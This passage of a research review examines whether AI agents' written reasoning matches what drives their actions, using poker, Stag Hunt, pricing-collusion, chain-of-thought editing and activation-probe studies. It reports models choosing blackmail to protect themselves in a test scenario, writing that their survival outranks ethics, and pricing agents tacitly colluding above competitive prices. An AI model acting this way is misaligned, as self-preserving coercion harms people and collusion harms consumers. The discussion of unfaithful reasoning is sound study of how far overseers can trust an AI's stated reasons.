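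To show that Haiku prefers caution, one would need to compare how often it broke the rule when the rule required a raise and when the rule required a fold.

A prompt experiment gives better evidence that Haiku was holding back. Wang gave two players the original prompt and two a version with instructions to apply the rule mechanically, leave out qualitative caveats and raise above the threshold "even with a weak-looking hand". Over 150 hands, misapplications made up 13.9% of decisions under the original prompt and 6.8% under the revised one. Agreement with the reference policy was 60.6% under the original and 68.8% under the revision. The intervals around these figures imply roughly 1,200 decisions under each prompt, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

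The same model made half as many mistakes after its instructions changed, so many of the original mistakes cannot have happened because it was unable to compare the numbers. Wang concludes that hedging partly explains why Haiku overrode its rule. A simpler explanation is that the original prompt told Haiku to write out the rule but never to obey it. The new prompt also both forbade caveats and ordered Haiku to raise. A version that only forbade caveats would show whether writing them made any difference.

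Even under the stricter prompt, 96.4% of the remaining misapplications were cautious.

### Whether a broken rule means a false reason

Haiku's call in the logged hand contradicts the RULE line, but that line was never a good guide to Haiku's reasons because Haiku copied its wording from the prompt. Haiku wrote the sentence about the hand's "marginal strength" itself, and that sentence may well give the real reason for the call. If so, Haiku honestly reported why it was not following the rule.

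The reason is also defensible. Pot odds help a player choose between calling and folding, but whether to raise depends on how the opponents will respond. Suppose Haiku raises by 10 chips and one opponent matches it. With an equity of 0.42, Haiku gets back an average of 0.42 × 20 = 8.4 of its 10 extra chips, a loss of 1.6. If two opponents match the raise, it gets back 12.6 and gains 2.6, but opponents who match a raise tend to hold better cards, which would lower Haiku's equity. Raising can also win chips by making opponents fold. The four lines therefore don't give enough information to decide whether Haiku should have raised.

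In the log, the sentence about marginal strength comes after the DECISION line, so it cannot have caused the call. It may still describe the real reason, or it may be a stock phrase that Haiku adds to any call.

A counterfactual test could separate these possibilities by stating an equity of 0.42 in every prompt and changing only the number of opponents. If Haiku raised much more often against one opponent than against three, its remark about "multiple opponents" would describe something that affects its decisions. If it called equally often against one and three, the remark would look more like a stock phrase. A similar test for "marginal strength" could use hands that look strong or weak but have the same stated equity.

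Printing the equity would also deal with the uncertainty about whether Haiku used the figure it wrote. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that models in games with hidden information often fail to act on accurate internal beliefs.

### A second measurement, from a coordination game

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, also counted mismatches between what agents say they will do and what they do. Groups of four language models played a Stag Hunt, in which each player chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four choose the stag, each gets 10 points, but if anyone chooses the hare, the players who chose the stag get nothing. A player who chooses the hare always gets 3. In each round, each player broadcast one word, then wrote its reasoning and chose.

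In 29 of 12,600 reasoning traces (0.2%), the agent stated one intention and then did the opposite. This is even lower than Wang's rates, and the intentions were stated in ordinary prose rather than on a labelled line. However, a choice between two actions leaves less room for confusion than a poker hand. El Mir and colleagues do not explain how they identified the 29 cases. If they counted only explicit contradictions, they would have missed cases where the intention was vague. They also left out responses that were still badly formatted after a second attempt.

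In the one example El Mir and colleagues give, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that "the safest choice is to Hunt Stag" and then chose the hare. The hare is the safe choice because it guarantees 3 points, so the mistake may have been in the sentence rather than the action. El Mir and colleagues suggest that such mismatches reflect a conflict inside the model between cooperating and defecting, but they did not test this.

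As in poker, an agent's action can match its conclusion even when that conclusion doesn't follow from its reasoning. In some games, a scripted player always broadcast "stag" and then chose the hare, so nobody could earn the 10 points. The other players still chose the stag half the time on average, though the rate was 98% in the first round and 38% in the fifth.

One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote in the fifth round of one game that a player had consistently hunted the hare despite similar signals in earlier rounds. It then cited the "consistent cooperative signaling" and the high payoff as its reasons for choosing the stag, and earned nothing. Its action matched its stated intention, so the trace would not count towards the 0.2%. The broadcast words may have persuaded it, or it may have chosen the stag out of a general habit of cooperating and mentioned the words because they were in the prompt.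 Replaying the fifth round with different words would help show which explanation is right.

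## Replacing a pricing agent's written reasons and watching its prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced the notes a pricing agent had written and checked whether its next price changed. In the poker and Stag Hunt experiments, researchers compared what agents wrote with what they did, without changing the written reasoning. The pricing paper dates from January 2024 and was revised in August 2026, but its replacement experiments use an early version of GPT-4.

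### Two sellers and two benchmark prices

Two agents each set the price of one product for 300 periods. The products differ a little, so a seller that charges more than its rival loses only some of its customers. Each agent receives both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, along with its own sales and profits. It is told that a unit costs 1 to produce, but not how demand depends on price or that its rival is a computer program. The agents can communicate only through their prices.

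If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, seller 1 sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

and earns a profit of (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The final 1 in the formula stands for customers who buy from neither seller. In some runs, Fish and colleagues multiplied all money amounts by 3.2 or 10, in case the model reacted to the size of the numbers. The figures below undo that scaling.

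The experiment has two benchmark prices. At the Nash price, 1.47, neither seller can earn more in a single period by changing only its own price, and each earns about 22.3 per period. At the monopoly price, 1.92, the sellers' combined profit is as high as possible, and each earns about 33.8 per period.

The monopoly price is hard to sustain because each seller is tempted to undercut it. If one seller drops to 1.65 while the other stays at 1.92, the formula gives the first a profit of about 41, roughly 7 more than before the cut, and the second about 20. But if the rival retaliates and both end up at the Nash price, each earns 11.5 less per period than at the monopoly price, so one such period more than cancels the gain. A seller that expects retaliation therefore has good reason to keep its price high, even without any agreement.

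### The notes and the two prompts

The model has no memory between periods, so each agent keeps two short files, one for its plans and one for its insights. In every response, the agent writes its observations, then new versions of both files, and finally a price. Its next prompt includes both files and a statement that a previous copy of the agent wrote them. A note can therefore affect both the price that follows it in the same response and the price in the next period.

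The notes do not always match the agent's behaviour. In one printed example, the agent wrote in its insights that the ideal price was $0.25 to $0.50 below the rival's, and it planned to continue pricing in that range. But in each of the previous four rounds, it had priced only $0.05 to $0.10 below the rival's latest price.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, P1 and P2. Both tell the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. P1 adds that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability." P2 encourages risky or aggressive experiments and reminds the agent that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold."

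Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times and averaged the prices over the last 50 periods. Both prompts led to prices above the Nash level. P2's prices averaged 1.69, while P1's were substantially higher and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. The reminder in P2 gave the agents no new information. When asked whether a price below the competitor's would typically sell more, the model answered yes all 20 times under each prompt.

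*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and also found a gap between the prompts, though prices were lower overall. Prices exceeded the Nash price in 76% of the P1 runs but only 29% of the P2 runs, and the average P2 price was below the Nash price.

Agents that charge high prices often write that they want to avoid price wars. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of patient agents gave this reason and priced about 22% above the Nash level. But a prompt that makes an agent cautious could produce both the high price and the remark, so Fish and colleagues tested such remarks by changing the agents' notes.

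### Implanting a different note

Fish and colleagues call their method implantation. It relies on the fact that an experimenter can return a finished run to any earlier point and continue from there:

1. They split the agents' plans into sentences and chose three from P1 runs that clearly expressed a wish to avoid price wars. One began, "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war."
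2. They reset a run to the start of one of periods 2 to 13, keeping its prompt and market history.
3. They replaced one agent's plans with one of the three sentences and emptied its insights file, in case the insights contradicted the new plan.
4. The agent wrote a new response and set a price.
5. They compared this price with the one the agent had originally set in that period.

Testing three sentences on two agents over 12 periods in each of 42 runs gave 3,024 new prices. Fish and colleagues then repeated this with four sentences about undercutting, such as a plan to "undercut the competitor's price by a consistent margin", which gave another 4,032. The table shows the average change in price.

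| Implanted note | P1 runs | P2 runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.020 | +0.058 | +0.039 |
| Undercut the rival | −0.050 | −0.025 | −0.038 |

All of these changes are statistically significant but small. A rise of 0.039 is about 9% of the gap between the Nash price and the monopoly price.

### Whether the words moved the price

One kind of note raised prices and the other lowered them, which is good evidence that the agent responds to what its notes contain. The resets used the same periods and histories, and the insights file was empty in both cases, so the empty file cannot explain the difference. The two effects differed by 0.070 under P1 and 0.083 under P2.

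The effect of each note by itself is less clear, because Fish and colleagues compared each new price with one that followed a full set of notes. If emptying both files would have raised prices by 0.02, then the price-war note would have raised them by only 0.019 more, and the undercutting note would have lowered them by 0.058. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their measure combines several changes. A run with blank files, or with a neutral sentence in place of the plan, would separate their effects.

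Separate tests with a single seller show that the notes matter in general. When GPT-4 kept both its plans file and its insights file, it settled on the best price in all 12 runs. When the researchers emptied both files after every period, it did so in only 6. It did so in 12 runs when they emptied only the insights, and in 11 when they emptied only the plans.

An implanted note may also work simply as an instruction. An agent that obeyed "Avoid drastic price drops" would keep its price up even if concern about price wars played no part in its decision. To test the reason separately, an experimenter could implant the instruction without the reason, or only a statement that the rival matches every price cut with one of its own. If only the instruction raised prices, the concern about price wars would have had no effect of its own. The agents' real notes are also mostly instructions, so this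 objection does not make the experiment artificial. But the experiment shows only that agents follow written plans, not that they act on the reasons in those plans.

### Whether the agent's own note caused its original price

The concern that Fish and colleagues implanted, about avoiding price wars, was very rare in the agents' original plans. Of the 88,419 sentences in those plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The runs produced 25,200 sets of plans, so at least 99% of the sets never mentioned price wars. Written concern about price wars can therefore hardly explain why prices were high in run after run.

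Fish and colleagues argue that P1 makes its agents inclined to avoid price wars, though the agents seldom write about this. Their evidence is that the price-war note raised prices less under P1, as if the agents were already concerned about price wars. The undercutting note also had less effect under P2, whose agents wrote about undercutting more often.

When agents under both prompts received the same price-war note, P1's prices rose by 0.038 less than P2's. When they received the same undercutting note, P1's prices fell by 0.025 more. If P1's agents were already charging more in these early periods, giving both groups the same note brought their prices closer together, which suggests that the agents' own notes had helped to keep them apart. But an agent whose price is already high has less room to raise it and more room to cut it, which could produce the same pattern.

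Implantation shows that the agent's notes can affect its prices. Because the P1 prompt stays in place throughout, implantation does not show how much of P1's effect passes through the notes and how much takes what *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) calls a shortcut from prompt to answer.

Another of Fish and colleagues' experiments suggests that agents can write more about price wars without charging higher prices. They changed P2 to tell agents that earlier profit is preferable to later profit, which should make a price cut more attractive. The average price hardly moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, but concern about price wars was 1.8 times as likely to appear in the agents' plans. The extra concern may have raised prices while the instruction about time lowered them by the same amount. A simpler explanation is that mentioning the future led the model to write more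 about future dangers, with little effect on what it charged.

The danger may not have been very real either. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price depended on the previous period's prices:

price now = constant + γ × own last price + δ × rival's last price

Under P1, γ was 0.484 and δ was 0.103. Under P2, they were 0.280 and 0.022. So when a rival cut its price by 0.10, a P1 agent's next price was about 0.01 lower and a P2 agent's about 0.002 lower. Fish and colleagues see this as consistent with rewards and punishments, which were stronger under P1. But the punishment was very mild, and when a P1 agent competed with a P2 agent, the P2 agent charged less and earned more. The estimate reflects only the price changes that occurred, so agents might still retaliate harder against a sudden deep cut. An exaggerated fear can also be an agent's real reason, just as a poker player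 can raise because it has overestimated its hand.

The most direct test would start from plans in which an agent wrote about a price war unprompted. The experimenter would delete only the sentence about the price war, then run the next period many times with and without it. If the average price were lower without it, the sentence would have been helping to keep the price up. The test would still cover only the notes the agent reads, because the agent writes new observations and plans before it sets a price, and implantation doesn't control what it writes there.

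### GPT-5.2 and a repeated auction

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with GPT-5.2, a reasoning model from December 2025, using only P1. The average price over the last 50 periods was 1.79 and the median was 1.72, so high prices were not unique to GPT-4. Average profit was 27.2 per seller, about halfway between the Nash and monopoly levels.

They also tried GPT-4 in a repeated first-price auction. In each round, two bidders who value the item equally compete for it, then learn the lowest bid that would have won. In a one-time auction, both would bid their full value in equilibrium and earn nothing. One prompt reminded the bidders that lower bids mean lower payments when they win, and the other that higher bids win more often.

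With the reminder about payments, bidders often bid well below their value and earned an average of 11.5% of it per auction, compared with 0.6% with the reminder about winning, when they bid close to their full value. For an item worth 50, those averages are 5.75 and 0.30. If both bidders had bid almost nothing and shared the wins equally, each would have averaged about 25.

In one auction printed in the paper, the agent valued the item at $1 and won the first round with a bid of $0.90, then learned that $0.30 would have been enough. It wrote that it would test a bid well below its value, bid $0.40 and lost to a bid of $0.50. The bid fits the plan written before it well, but the low winning price in the prompt could have produced both. Fish and colleagues report implantation results only for GPT-4 in the pricing market, so their results don't show how far written plans drive the bids, or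 the prices GPT-5.2 sets.

### Editing reasoning in other tasks

Editing a model's text to see whether its answer changes is an older method than the pricing experiments. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut its reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, reworded it or replaced it with rows of dots.

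One question asks what percentage of a population owns at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. The researchers changed the 24% in the model's reasoning to 20%. The model used the altered figure to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The model relied on its reasoning much more for some tasks than for others. The reasoning changed its answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% on three sets of school-level science questions. Rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning did not come merely from having more text to process. Rewording the reasoning did little harm, which is evidence against a hidden code in the phrasing. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger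 model, perhaps because the larger one could more often answer without reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues treat each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure. They had no independent view of the model's real process to check its reasoning against.

*RFEval* shows similar variation. In it, Han and colleagues plant a flawed argument and require both coherent text and some change in the reasoning or the answer. They score a case only if the planted argument opposes the model's original position, because otherwise an unchanged answer would be uninformative.

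The pass rate ranged from 73.3% for Qwen3-32B to 26.1% for Mistral's Magistral-Small. By subject, it ranged from 70.2% on legal questions to 28.1% on mathematics and 24.2% on code. Han and colleagues suggest that mathematics and code scored low because a model has to repair an error to reach a valid result, and often does so without mentioning it. OpenAI's open models tended to break off right after the planted argument and continue with a different view. The Qwen and DeepSeek models more often went along with the argument in their reasoning, then gave an answer that did not follow from it.

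The published definition requires something to change, so a model that points out the flaw in the planted argument and openly returns to its original answer fails the test. A pricing agent that read an implanted note, wrote that the note no longer suited the market and kept its price would fail too, even though its text would explain the price. Han and colleagues found that a lack of any change caused fewer failures than incoherence did, so this problem affects only part of the 49.7% that failed.

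Han and colleagues limited their main results to open models because companies often block edits to the reasoning traces of closed ones. When they put the planted argument into the conversation instead, the models frequently treated it as something the user had written. Fish and colleagues could experiment on GPT-4 because its notes were part of the prompt, which anyone can edit.

Models may also notice that someone has edited their text. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that recent reasoning models detect such changes only slightly better than chance. But in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang and Mahajan, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, recognised 9–35% of inserted passages that went against its preferences. Models also often returned to their usual answer without reporting anything wrong. An edit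 can therefore fail to change a decision because the model rejected the inserted text, even if the model's own reasoning would have affected the decision.

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) applies these edits to what it calls agents, but its evidence is too weak to rely on. It reversed the first step of GPT-4o's reasoning and reported that the answer stayed essentially the same in 76.7% of cases. The paper describes a dataset of 500 questions but bases this figure on 30 reasoning traces. It also gives separate rates of 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics, which would require at least 40 traces. The model was only answering questions, such as one about global warming, and Khanzadeh notes that it often spotted the contradiction and corrected itself in later steps. In those cases, the later reasoning may well have led to the answer.

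### Using text the model would have written itself

The notes that Fish and colleagues implanted came from other runs, which may have weakened their effect. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models in a scenario where the model can blackmail a man over an affair, apparently to protect itself. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences that were handwritten, came from other models or had been written by the same model in other contexts had little effect on how often it chose blackmail. The researchers then had the model continue its own reasoning many times from the same point and picked continuations that expressed the same idea. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

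The difference seems to arise because borrowed sentences often don't fit what comes before them, so the model ignores or overrides them. A pricing agent reads its notes at the start of a new period rather than partway through its reasoning, so a borrowed note may disrupt it less. Still, the 0.039 could understate how strongly an agent responds to a concern that arises from its own market history.

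The models that Macar and colleagues studied also sometimes wrote that their survival took precedence over ethics, but removing such statements had almost no effect on whether they chose blackmail. Sentences that laid out the plan had more influence. Because a model often writes a deleted idea again a few sentences later, the researchers kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. In the pricing market, an agent whose note about price wars has been removed could likewise write the same concern in its new observations before it sets a price.

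To apply this method to the pricing agent, an experimenter would rerun the response in which the agent writes its notes, sort the notes by whether they mention price wars, and give each one to the agent in the same next period. Every note would then suit the market history. But fewer than one set of plans in a hundred mentioned a price war in the original runs, and at that rate it would take over 3,000 reruns to collect 30 that did. Starting from situations in which the agent had already mentioned a price war would probably help. The experimenter would also have to check what else the notes contained, because a note that warns of a price war may also be more likely to name a high price.

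## What the network encodes about an opponent and what it reports

Our bidder needs some estimate of where its rival will stop before it can choose a bid, but it may never put that estimate into words. Rewriting a pricing agent's notes tests only what the agent has written. Researchers can look for the estimate itself in the numbers a network computes while it reads the prompt. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu did this in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, first posted in May 2026, with three open models playing games with hidden information.

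### Activations and probes

A language model converts each token of its prompt into a long list of numbers, which dozens of layers revise in turn, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. The model calculates the probabilities of the next token from the final version of the last token's list, so anything in the prompt that affects its move must affect that list.

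A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into an estimate. To estimate the probability that an opponent will play action A, it calculates

p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b))

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations, w₁, w₂ and so on are their weights, and b is a constant. In an invented network with only two activations, 2.0 and −1.0, weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and a b of zero would give a total of 0.7 and an estimate of 0.67. A real probe reads thousands of activations. Researchers run the model on many games whose answers they know and adjust the weights and b until the probe's estimates fit those answers. They leave the model unchanged and judge the probe on new games.

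Sobotka and colleagues define a model's internal belief as the most accurate estimate that a linear probe can read at the point where the model selects its action. Their definition does not assume that the model uses the estimate.

### Three games with something hidden

The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B. In the repeated game, two players choose A or B at the same time. In the prompt that Sobotka and colleagues print, an agent that plays A gets 4.2 points if the opponent plays A and 4.4 if the opponent plays B. An agent that plays B gets 9.6 points if the opponent plays A and 7.9 if the opponent plays B. The prompt then lists both players' moves in eight earlier rounds, and the agent must reply with only the letter of its next action.

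The opponent played A with a fixed probability, which the model had to infer from a record of 0 to 30 earlier rounds. The researchers told the model in the prompt that it had played these rounds, but for this test they had generated both players' moves at random from fixed probabilities.

The second game was a simplified poker for three players. Each player gets one card from a deck of 20 numbered cards, and the highest card wins. The third was The Chameleon, a party game for four. Three players know which of 16 words is secret, and the fourth, the chameleon, has to bluff. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is.

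To get the model's own estimates, the researchers gave it the same information in a separate prompt that ended with a question. In the repeated game, they asked for the opponent's "most likely policy" as a probability for each action. They scored these answers and the probe's estimates by their distance from the true probabilities. If the opponent plays A 60% of the time and the estimate is 75%, the distance is 0.15. For cards, words and identities, they counted correct answers.

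| Game | What the model had to infer | Test games | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated game | Opponent's probability of playing A | 800 | Probe |
| Repeated game, no earlier rounds | Nash equilibrium | 800 | Probe |
| Poker | Opponent's card | 400 | Probe |
| The Chameleon | Secret word | 230 | Model's answer |
| The Chameleon | Who the chameleon is | 230 | Probe |

The paper shows the sizes of these gaps only in a bar chart. Its text describes the models' answers as markedly worse than the probes and sometimes barely better than always guessing the average or most common value. The answers about the Nash equilibrium, the pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone, were worse than that simple guess. But an equilibrium depends only on the payoffs, so that comparison does not measure how well a model reads a rival's record.

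The test for the secret word, the exception, was not directly comparable either. The researchers could not train an ordinary linear probe to choose among hundreds of words, so they compared the model's activations with its stored representation of each candidate word.

### A trained probe and an untrained answer

The comparison favours the probe, because the researchers fitted it to 2,600 repeated games with the correct answers attached, while the model was only asked a question. If an opponent has played A in both of two rounds, the "most likely policy", taken literally, is to play A every time. But the researchers drew the opponents' probabilities evenly from 0 to 1, so the average probability of A after two As is (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.75. The opponent's true probability is on average 0.25 away from an answer of 1, but only about 0.16 away from 0.75.

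A probe can learn this correction from its training games, whereas the model had no information about how the researchers had chosen the opponents. The probe's advantage shrinks as the record gets longer, so it can explain only part of the gap.

Training can substantially change how accurate a model's answers are compared with a probe on its activations. In an older study, *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-J judged factual claims correctly 50.4% of the time when asked, while a probe on its activations scored 71.0%. They then trained a similar model, GPT-2 XL, to answer such questions. Its answers were more accurate than a probe on the model before this training by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two sets of questions, and less accurate by 1.7 points on a third. Much of the probes' original advantage came from better calibration, meaning their confidence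 more closely matched how often they were right.

Training does not always make a model's answers as accurate as the probes. In *Can Language Model Understand Word Semantics as A Chatbot?* (2024), it improved models' answers about word meanings, but the probes still did better. Both studies used models far weaker than Llama 3.1 70B. Training Llama on the same 2,600 games to state its opponents' strategies would be a fairer test of whether it can report what the probe finds.

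### Whether the model had worked out the answer

A probe might also do some of the inference itself. If the activations only store the opponent's past moves, a probe can estimate how often the opponent plays A by adding them up. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor on the raw record of moves, without Llama's activations. It estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did.

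This weakens the result that matters most for a bidding agent. Our bidder's remark that its rival "tends to stop around 40" also summarizes a short record. A probe could read 40 from the bidder's activations whether the bidder had computed the average or only stored 38, 41 and 40. The researchers also selected layer 10 for this probe in Llama and Qwen, the earliest of the six layers they tried, which is consistent with the estimate staying close to the raw record.

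The evidence of inference is better for two other quantities, the Nash equilibrium and which of two described types of opponent the agent was facing. The probe identified both at well above chance, while the raw-record predictor did no better than chance. Neither quantity is a simple weighted sum of the facts in the prompt, so the network must have transformed those facts in a useful way.

A flexible probe can also score well by memorising its training examples. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a common check, which is to train the probe on random labels and see how much it can memorise. Sobotka and colleagues used a different check that penalises probes for needing many examples. They calculated how many bits it would take to send the opponents' types to someone who already had the activations. At the best layer, sending the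 types without the activations would take 1.85 times as many bits for Llama, 1.82 for Qwen and 1.20 for gpt-oss. So the activations contained information about the type, though much less in gpt-oss.

### The first and latest moves

Sobotka and colleagues also tested how easily a probe could recover each of the opponent's past moves from Llama's activations in round 15. The probe reached near-perfect accuracy on the first and latest moves after about 20 passes through the training data. It took longest to learn the moves in the middle.

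The researchers warn that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start, cheating in the middle and cooperating again near the end. The worry is reasonable, but the experiment measured how easy the moves were to read, and the model may not give more weight to the easiest ones when it decides.

Reordering the record would test this directly. An opponent that plays A with a fixed probability is equally likely to produce the same moves in any order, so the order should not affect the agent's choice. If moving the As from the middle to the two ends made the agent act as if A were more likely, the first and latest rounds would be influencing it more than the others. Our bidder's record is too short to have many middle rounds, but an experimenter could give it 40, 31, 30, 32 and 41, then the same figures in the order 31, 40, 30, 41 and 32. If it bid more in the first case, its claim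 about what the rival "tends to" do would mostly describe the two ends of the record. A rival can change over time, though, so some extra weight on the latest figure might be sensible.

### Updating an estimate after one move

In one version of the repeated game, the prompt describes two types of opponent. The first plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. Suppose the agent considers them equally likely, and then the opponent plays A. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

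new odds of the second type = old odds × 0.63/0.28 = 1 × 2.25

The probability of the second type should therefore rise from 50% to 69%. An agent that underreacts might multiply the odds by only 1.5 instead of 2.25 and end up at 60%. On the logarithmic scale that Sobotka and colleagues use, this is half the correct update, since ln 1.5 is half of ln 2.25.

They measured how closely changes in the models' estimates correlated with the changes Bayes' rule requires. In early rounds, the probes' estimates followed the rule much better than the models' stated estimates did, but both got worse as games went on. The probes' correlation fell below half its starting value by round 10 of the repeated game and by the third turn of the other two games. Llama's internal estimates at first moved by about the right amount and later by too little.

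Some of this decline may come from the probe. If an agent is already 98% sure that it faces the second type, another A should raise that to only 99.1%. On the logarithmic scale this is as large an update as the one from 50% to 69%, but a probe could easily miss it, and it would rarely change the agent's move. The researchers could test GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only by asking for their estimates, which also drifted, though more slowly.

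Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, found a related weakness in Llama 3.1 70B's stated estimates in two-player poker. Across 1,084 estimates of the opponent's hand, the model was slightly closer to what the cards alone implied than to what the cards and the opponent's actions implied together. An agent like this could write about its opponent's betting and still give it too little weight.

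### Better payoffs in 95% of games

Sobotka and colleagues then calculated how an agent would do if it always chose the best action given the probe's estimate, and they report that its payoffs would rise in about 95% of the repeated games. They see this as evidence of a gap between belief and action, in which the model has good information about its opponent but fails to use it.

The 95% figure is less striking than it sounds, partly because of what the researchers compared. Their chart of gains in individual games uses the probabilities the model gave to A and B, rather than the letter it would have written. With the printed payoffs and an opponent that plays A half the time, playing B earns an average of 8.75 points and playing A earns 4.30. A model that gives B a probability of 90% has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 8.75 + 0.1 × 4.30 = 8.305, so always playing B counts as an improvement.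 But the researchers had the models output the most likely token every time, so this model would have played B anyway. If the 95% comes from the same comparison, it includes games in which the model would have made the right move.

The opponent's strategy is also often irrelevant. With the printed payoffs, B is better whatever the opponent does. The researchers drew the agent's payoffs at random, so in about half of all games one action is better against both of the opponent's moves. Even if that half included all of the 5% of games without an improvement, about 45% of all games would still be among the 95% with one. In those games, the agent could have gained without knowing anything about its opponent.

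A preference for certain letters explains some of the bad play. Llama often gave the best action a probability above 90% when that action was called A, and a much lower one when it was called B. The preference for A remained when the researchers listed B first. This does not look like a failure to act on a belief about a rival.

GPT-5.4 mini did much better. The researchers had no access to its activations, so they calculated the best responses to its stated estimates instead. Playing those responses would have improved its payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games.

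### Changing the estimate inside the network

An accurate probe cannot show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later steps never use. In one experiment by Sobotka and colleagues, the probe became less accurate as they made the opponent's type harder to infer. But in the hardest version, Llama chose the best action against the true type in 94% of games and Qwen in 86%, more often than in the easiest version. The researchers suggest that the models may have based their choices directly on the record and the payoffs, without working out the type.

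To test whether the estimates affect the moves, they changed the activations while the model was running, a method called steering. They added a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations, which raises or lowers the probe's estimate without changing the prompt. They then compared the steered model's action probabilities with those the model produced when the opponent really had the corresponding strategy.

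In the repeated game, steering moved the probabilities closer to this target in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, it did so in about 50%. The activations that the probe reads therefore seem to have some influence on the moves in the repeated game, but not a reliable one. Pushing the activations equally hard in a random direction would be a useful comparison, since any large disturbance can change what a model does.

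The weak effect could mean that the model has an accurate estimate and uses it badly, or that it chooses its move using other activations, which the steering barely touched. Sobotka and colleagues treat the second possibility as one way the first can happen. They argue that in either case the model failed to exploit accurate information that its later layers could easily read. This is a fair criticism of how the model plays, but if the move depended on other activations, it would be wrong to say that the model believed one thing about its opponent and acted against that belief.

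Researchers can also remove the information that a probe reads and see whether behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Elazar and colleagues did this and found that a probe's accuracy need not match how much the task depends on the information. Removing an agent's estimate of its opponent would show whether its usual moves depend on that estimate, while steering shows only that pushing the network's activations in a chosen direction can change those moves.

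### Writing the estimate into the prompt

Sobotka and colleagues also wrote the probe's estimate into the prompt and asked for a move. This changed the models' choices considerably and reduced Llama's preference for the letter A, but it did not consistently raise payoffs. In the repeated game, an agent told that its opponent plays A 70% of the time still has to calculate which of its own actions earns more, and it may fail at that step.

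The result fits the pricing experiments, in which agents responded to notes that Fish and colleagues had implanted. A written estimate of a rival can affect the agent's next move, even if a similar estimate in its activations had little effect. But the researchers supplied the text in both experiments. An agent that writes its own estimate may have already chosen its move, or it may write a figure quite different from the one the probe decodes from its activations.

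### Accurate reports and real reasons

The prompt for each move asked for a bare action or a single word, so the models gave no reasons for what they did. They reported on their opponents in answers to separate questions, and made no move after answering. In the paper's discussion, Sobotka and colleagues say that the models form beliefs they do not faithfully report in text. However, they measured accuracy, by comparing both the probe's estimates and the models' answers with the truth.

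In bidding, as in poker, a wrong estimate can be the real reason for a move. Suppose a probe correctly reads from our bidder's activations that the rival will stop at 40, but the bidder says 45 when asked and then bids 46. The bidder's answer explains the bid better than the probe's reading does. The researchers warn against using the gap between probes and answers to judge how much the internal estimates influence a model's decisions.

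A better test would use games in which the two estimates imply different best moves. Suppose A is the better action only if the opponent plays A more than half the time. If the probe reads 0.4 and the model answers 0.6, B is the better move by the probe's estimate and A by the model's answer. Over many such games, the model's moves would show which estimate they follow more often. The experimenter would have to swap the letters in half the games to cancel out any preference the model has for one letter.

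Agents that reason in writing before they move may report their estimates better. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned this way, and they gave much more accurate estimates than the models that answered directly and showed little of the preference for certain letters. Sonnet's reasoning traces included its beliefs about the opponent's strategy. Nobody outside the companies that make these models can probe them, so the experiment could not show whether their written estimates matched their internal ones.

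In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared a probe of a model's activations with the model's written reasoning. The model has 8 billion parameters and forecasts real events, and some of the researchers work for Eternis, the company that built it. When they removed news articles from the prompt, the size of the change in the forecast had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the change in the probe's reading and only 0.22 with the change in the reasoning trace. The activations therefore reflected some influences that the text left out. But they had trained the probe to predict whether a forecast was correct, so its reading could not show what the model had concluded from any particular article.

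## How early the decision forms within the written reasoning

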